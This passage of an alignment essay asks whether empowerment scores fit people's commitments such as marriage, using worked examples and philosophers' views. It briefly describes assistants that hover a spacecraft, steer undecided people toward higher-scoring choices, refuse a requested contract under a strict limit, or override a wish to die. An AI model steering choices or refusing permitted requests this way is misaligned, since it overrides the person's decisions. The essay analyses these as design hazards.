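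If every branch can reopen, the theorem's assumption may hold. The proof relies on the distant future being the same whatever the person does now. Signing and declining then lead to the same long-run prospects, as in the flat landscape. The theorem therefore supports empowerment in general as a sign of reward, but gives almost no support to a score that favours one binding commitment over another.

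The theorem also gives a weak guarantee to people whose wishes are already obvious. A devoted wife's decision to stay carries almost no information. If her other choices also carry little, the theorem guarantees her a reward only slightly above zero, even if this marriage is exactly the life she hoped for.

### Saving options and spending them

In comments on Cannell's essay, Stephen Zhao argues that human empowerment is not a safe target to maximise because people do not want the most control at every moment. For example, tourists take submarine trips deep in the ocean, and environmental protesters volunteer to be tied to trees. Zhao writes that at some point people want to be able to commit to a decision and its consequences, even if that reduces their empowerment. As evidence, he cites the assistant in *AvE* that kept a spacecraft hovering when its designers gave empowerment too much weight.

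Cannell replied that hovering maximises only short-term empowerment. In a more realistic world the craft would run out of fuel, and the pilot would have years of life after landing, so a longer horizon would favour coming down. This is a good answer for the spacecraft, but it works less well for an unmarried person with a standing offer of marriage, who can often wait another year without lowering the score much.

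Cannell replied to the submarine example that people who seem to give up empowerment are often converting one kind into another. The tourist gives up money and gains knowledge and a story to share with friends. True exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, are mostly short-term pleasures that an AI could learn about separately.

The conversion argument makes sense for many commitments. A couple who give up some freedom of movement may gain trust, support and a wider circle of relatives. But a conversion raises the score only if it yields more distinguishable outcomes than it uses up, and a modeller would have to count them to find out. Without a count, one could describe anything people value as some kind of empowerment, and the claim that empowerment follows their values would be untestable.

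Zhao also doubts that anyone can set the horizon well. Too short a horizon makes the AI short-sighted, while too long a horizon makes it always want people to save money and never let them spend it. Any fixed cut-off also creates odd cases around the cut-off date. Another commenter made the same point about saving, and Cannell agreed that long-term planning favours it. He suggested giving the AI a discount rate that matches the person's own, but added that taking this too far would break the convergence. A discount steep enough to let people live as they wish may therefore be too steep for Cannell's argument to apply.

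The hardest case in the discussion is a person who wants to die, since death scores zero at every horizon. Zhao considers it the clearest conflict between empowerment and what people want. Cannell believes an AI with the right values would prevent suicide, so he counts the example in favour of empowerment. Another comment in the thread points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and argues that it is sometimes the moral choice. They disagree about what is good for the person, which a longer horizon cannot settle.

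### Commitment as a means, and as a source of reasons

In an empowerment score, a commitment is a means, because the person gives up some outcomes to reach others. The commitment is worth making if the exchange is favourable. Gheaus gives a similar philosophical account in *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, arguing that commitment has only instrumental value and is by definition a cost. She builds on Cheshire Calhoun's article *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009). On their definition, committed people intend to follow through even when it would otherwise be rational to change their minds.

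Commitment helps people reach distant goals. Calhoun discusses the danger that a better offer will come along, but Gheaus thinks that difficulty is often the greater danger. Someone learning German may give up because the next lesson is tedious, even if they have nothing better to do. In marriage, commitment helps couples through the irritations of sharing a home, and so protects goods such as companionship, economic security and raising children.

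Gheaus still thinks it would be better if couples could secure these goods through love alone. People who love someone do not see that person as replaceable, so they don't have to decide against comparing them with others. She concludes that her argument supports legalizing temporary marriage and letting people divide marital rights among several relationships.

Much of this agrees with the worked examples. Goal-attainment power rises if a commitment makes someone more likely to finish what they start. If a couple stay together only out of love and could leave without losing anything else, staying together doesn't lower their scores at any horizon. But Gheaus compares the value of what a marriage protects with the value of what it rules out, while an empowerment score is based on the number of outcomes. A person who gave up twenty casual friendships for one good marriage could therefore lose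 empowerment without regretting the choice.

Commitment is partly a matter of how a person thinks. According to Gheaus, committed spouses do not compare their partners with other people, or at least do not let such comparisons decide whether they stay. Calhoun describes commitment as a readiness for refusals, including "resisting the live option of reconsidering the reasons for having the commitment". She doubts that people need to commit to particular people or projects to have an identity or a meaningful life, because a commitment to values can be enough. Commitments to particular people or projects do offer many people familiarity, since they can expect the future to resemble a life they already know. Gheaus regards the need for familiarity as a matter of temperament, and thinks people would be better off needing it less.

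Changing the horizon cannot make an empowerment score reflect the value of having settled a question. Suppose two women have identical marriages, with the same savings, job offers and divorce law. One asks herself every January whether to stay. The other decided on her wedding day and is glad not to think about it again. Both could bring about the same outcomes, so their n-step scores are equal for every n. Behaviour-based influence does differ between them, but it tends to be lower for the woman who has settled the question.

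A modeller could add peace of mind to the description as another outcome. Going from 8 outcomes to 9 would raise the person's score by 0.17 bits, but adding a job they would never take as the ninth outcome would raise it by the same amount.

Commitment may also change what a person has reason to do. Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, contrasts promises with the inner commitments people make in romantic relationships. A promise gives someone a reason to act because a norm already requires people to keep promises. An inner commitment, in her view, itself grounds the special reasons of a committed relationship. A wife would then have a reason to move across the country with her husband because she committed herself to him, not because of a general rule or his good qualities.

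Other philosophers may accept that a commitment settles a question without accepting that it creates reasons. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gary Chartier describes a commitment as a choice that the person treats as one they should not change at will. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious.

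Even if Chang is right, Gheaus could reply that having a reason to keep a commitment does not show that making it was good. But Chang's view would limit what anyone can learn beforehand. A modeller who asked a woman before her wedding what she had most reason to want would miss the reasons her vow would create. Extending the horizon would count more later outcomes but still miss those reasons.

### Protecting a person's means

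A defender of empowerment can accept all this and use the score only to protect a person's means, such as money, health, skills and the ability to leave, while the person decides what to do with them. On this view, a penalty for marriage is not advice against marrying.

This works if the assistant compares only its own actions and takes the person's decision as given. Once a woman has married, an assistant could help her keep up her qualifications and friendships. Both would raise her score within the marriage, and the penalty for having married would not affect the comparison. But if the assistant maximises the score while she is still deciding, it may steer her towards whichever choice scores higher. Protecting her resources can also conflict with the commitment. If she keeps all her savings separate, she can leave more easily, but her husband may be less confident that she will stay.

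A designer could make this smaller role explicit by using the score as a limit while the assistant pursues another aim. Heitzig and Potham mention two such rules: long-term power must not decrease over time, or it must not fall below its starting value. They warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. Illness and age can reduce a person's options whatever the assistant does, and the assistant would then have no permitted action.

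A strict limit also makes the result depend on the choice of horizon again. If the score could never fall below the 3 bits of ordinary life, the rule would forbid the original apprenticeship at horizons of up to three years and allow it at horizons of four years or more. It would forbid the contract that opens only 6 situations at every horizon, even for someone who wanted one of those 6 more than anything else.

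Checking for a minimum score at several horizons would do less damage. The assistant could raise a concern only when a commitment leaves fewer than 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, at every horizon. Both apprenticeships would pass, because they give 5 bits and 2.58 bits from the fourth year, but a contract that bound someone to a single post for life would fail. The assistant could then ask whether the person understood the terms, and help if they confirmed. The 2-bit minimum is arbitrary, but setting it wrong would lead to an unnecessary question or a missed warning, and the person would still make the decision.

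The designer must also decide whose actions the limit covers. The limit might forbid the assistant to leave a person with fewer options than if it did nothing. If an apprentice then asked it to send a signed contract, the assistant would have to refuse, because doing nothing gives the higher three-year score. The limit therefore needs an exception for carrying out the person's own considered decisions.

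### Weighting goals by what the person has endorsed

Goal-attainment power allows a more direct remedy. It usually gives equal weight to a person's ability to achieve each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could instead form beliefs about the person's actual goals and average the person's abilities to achieve them, weighted by those beliefs. Depending on how quickly the assistant learned and unlearned these beliefs, it would behave more like a purely empowering agent or more like an ordinary assistant that pursues known goals.

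The apprenticeship shows how much the weights can change. Take the one-time offer without quitting, with γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, and leave out the stages of training. Each qualified situation takes four years to reach after signing, so its capability counts as 0.9⁸, or 0.43. After declining, the 8 ordinary situations count as 0.83 on average. If the person gives a total weight w to the situations that signing opens and the rest to ordinary life, signing scores higher when

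0.43w > 0.83(1 − w)

So w must exceed about 66 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the contract opens 32 situations or 6, because the weights always add up to 1. The contract that opens only 6 situations scored lower than declining when every goal had equal weight, but with weighted goals it scores higher than declining for someone who clearly wants the trade.

The weights should come from both what people endorse when asked and how they behave. A wife may stay married out of habit or fear, and an assistant that learned only from her behaviour could conclude that she wanted to stay. It would then have less reason to protect her ability to leave.

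Even when a person sincerely endorses a commitment, the weight on being able to leave it should not fall to zero. Suppose that moving to a remote farm would raise a wife's chance of getting what she wants from her marriage from 0.90 to 0.92, but would make it impossible for her to leave. If all the weight is on the marriage, the weighted sum rises from 0.81 to 0.85, so the assistant would favour the move. If 5 per cent of the weight is on being able to leave, the sum falls from 0.82 to 0.80, so the assistant would no longer favour it.

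The designer also has to decide how long an endorsement lasts. If the weights drift back quickly towards all possible goals, the assistant will soon treat a vow as out of date and again count the person's lost options against the marriage. If the weights hardly drift, it may go on serving a marriage the person no longer wants. Asking again periodically would help, but being asked every year whether they still want to be married is a burden for someone who values having settled the question.
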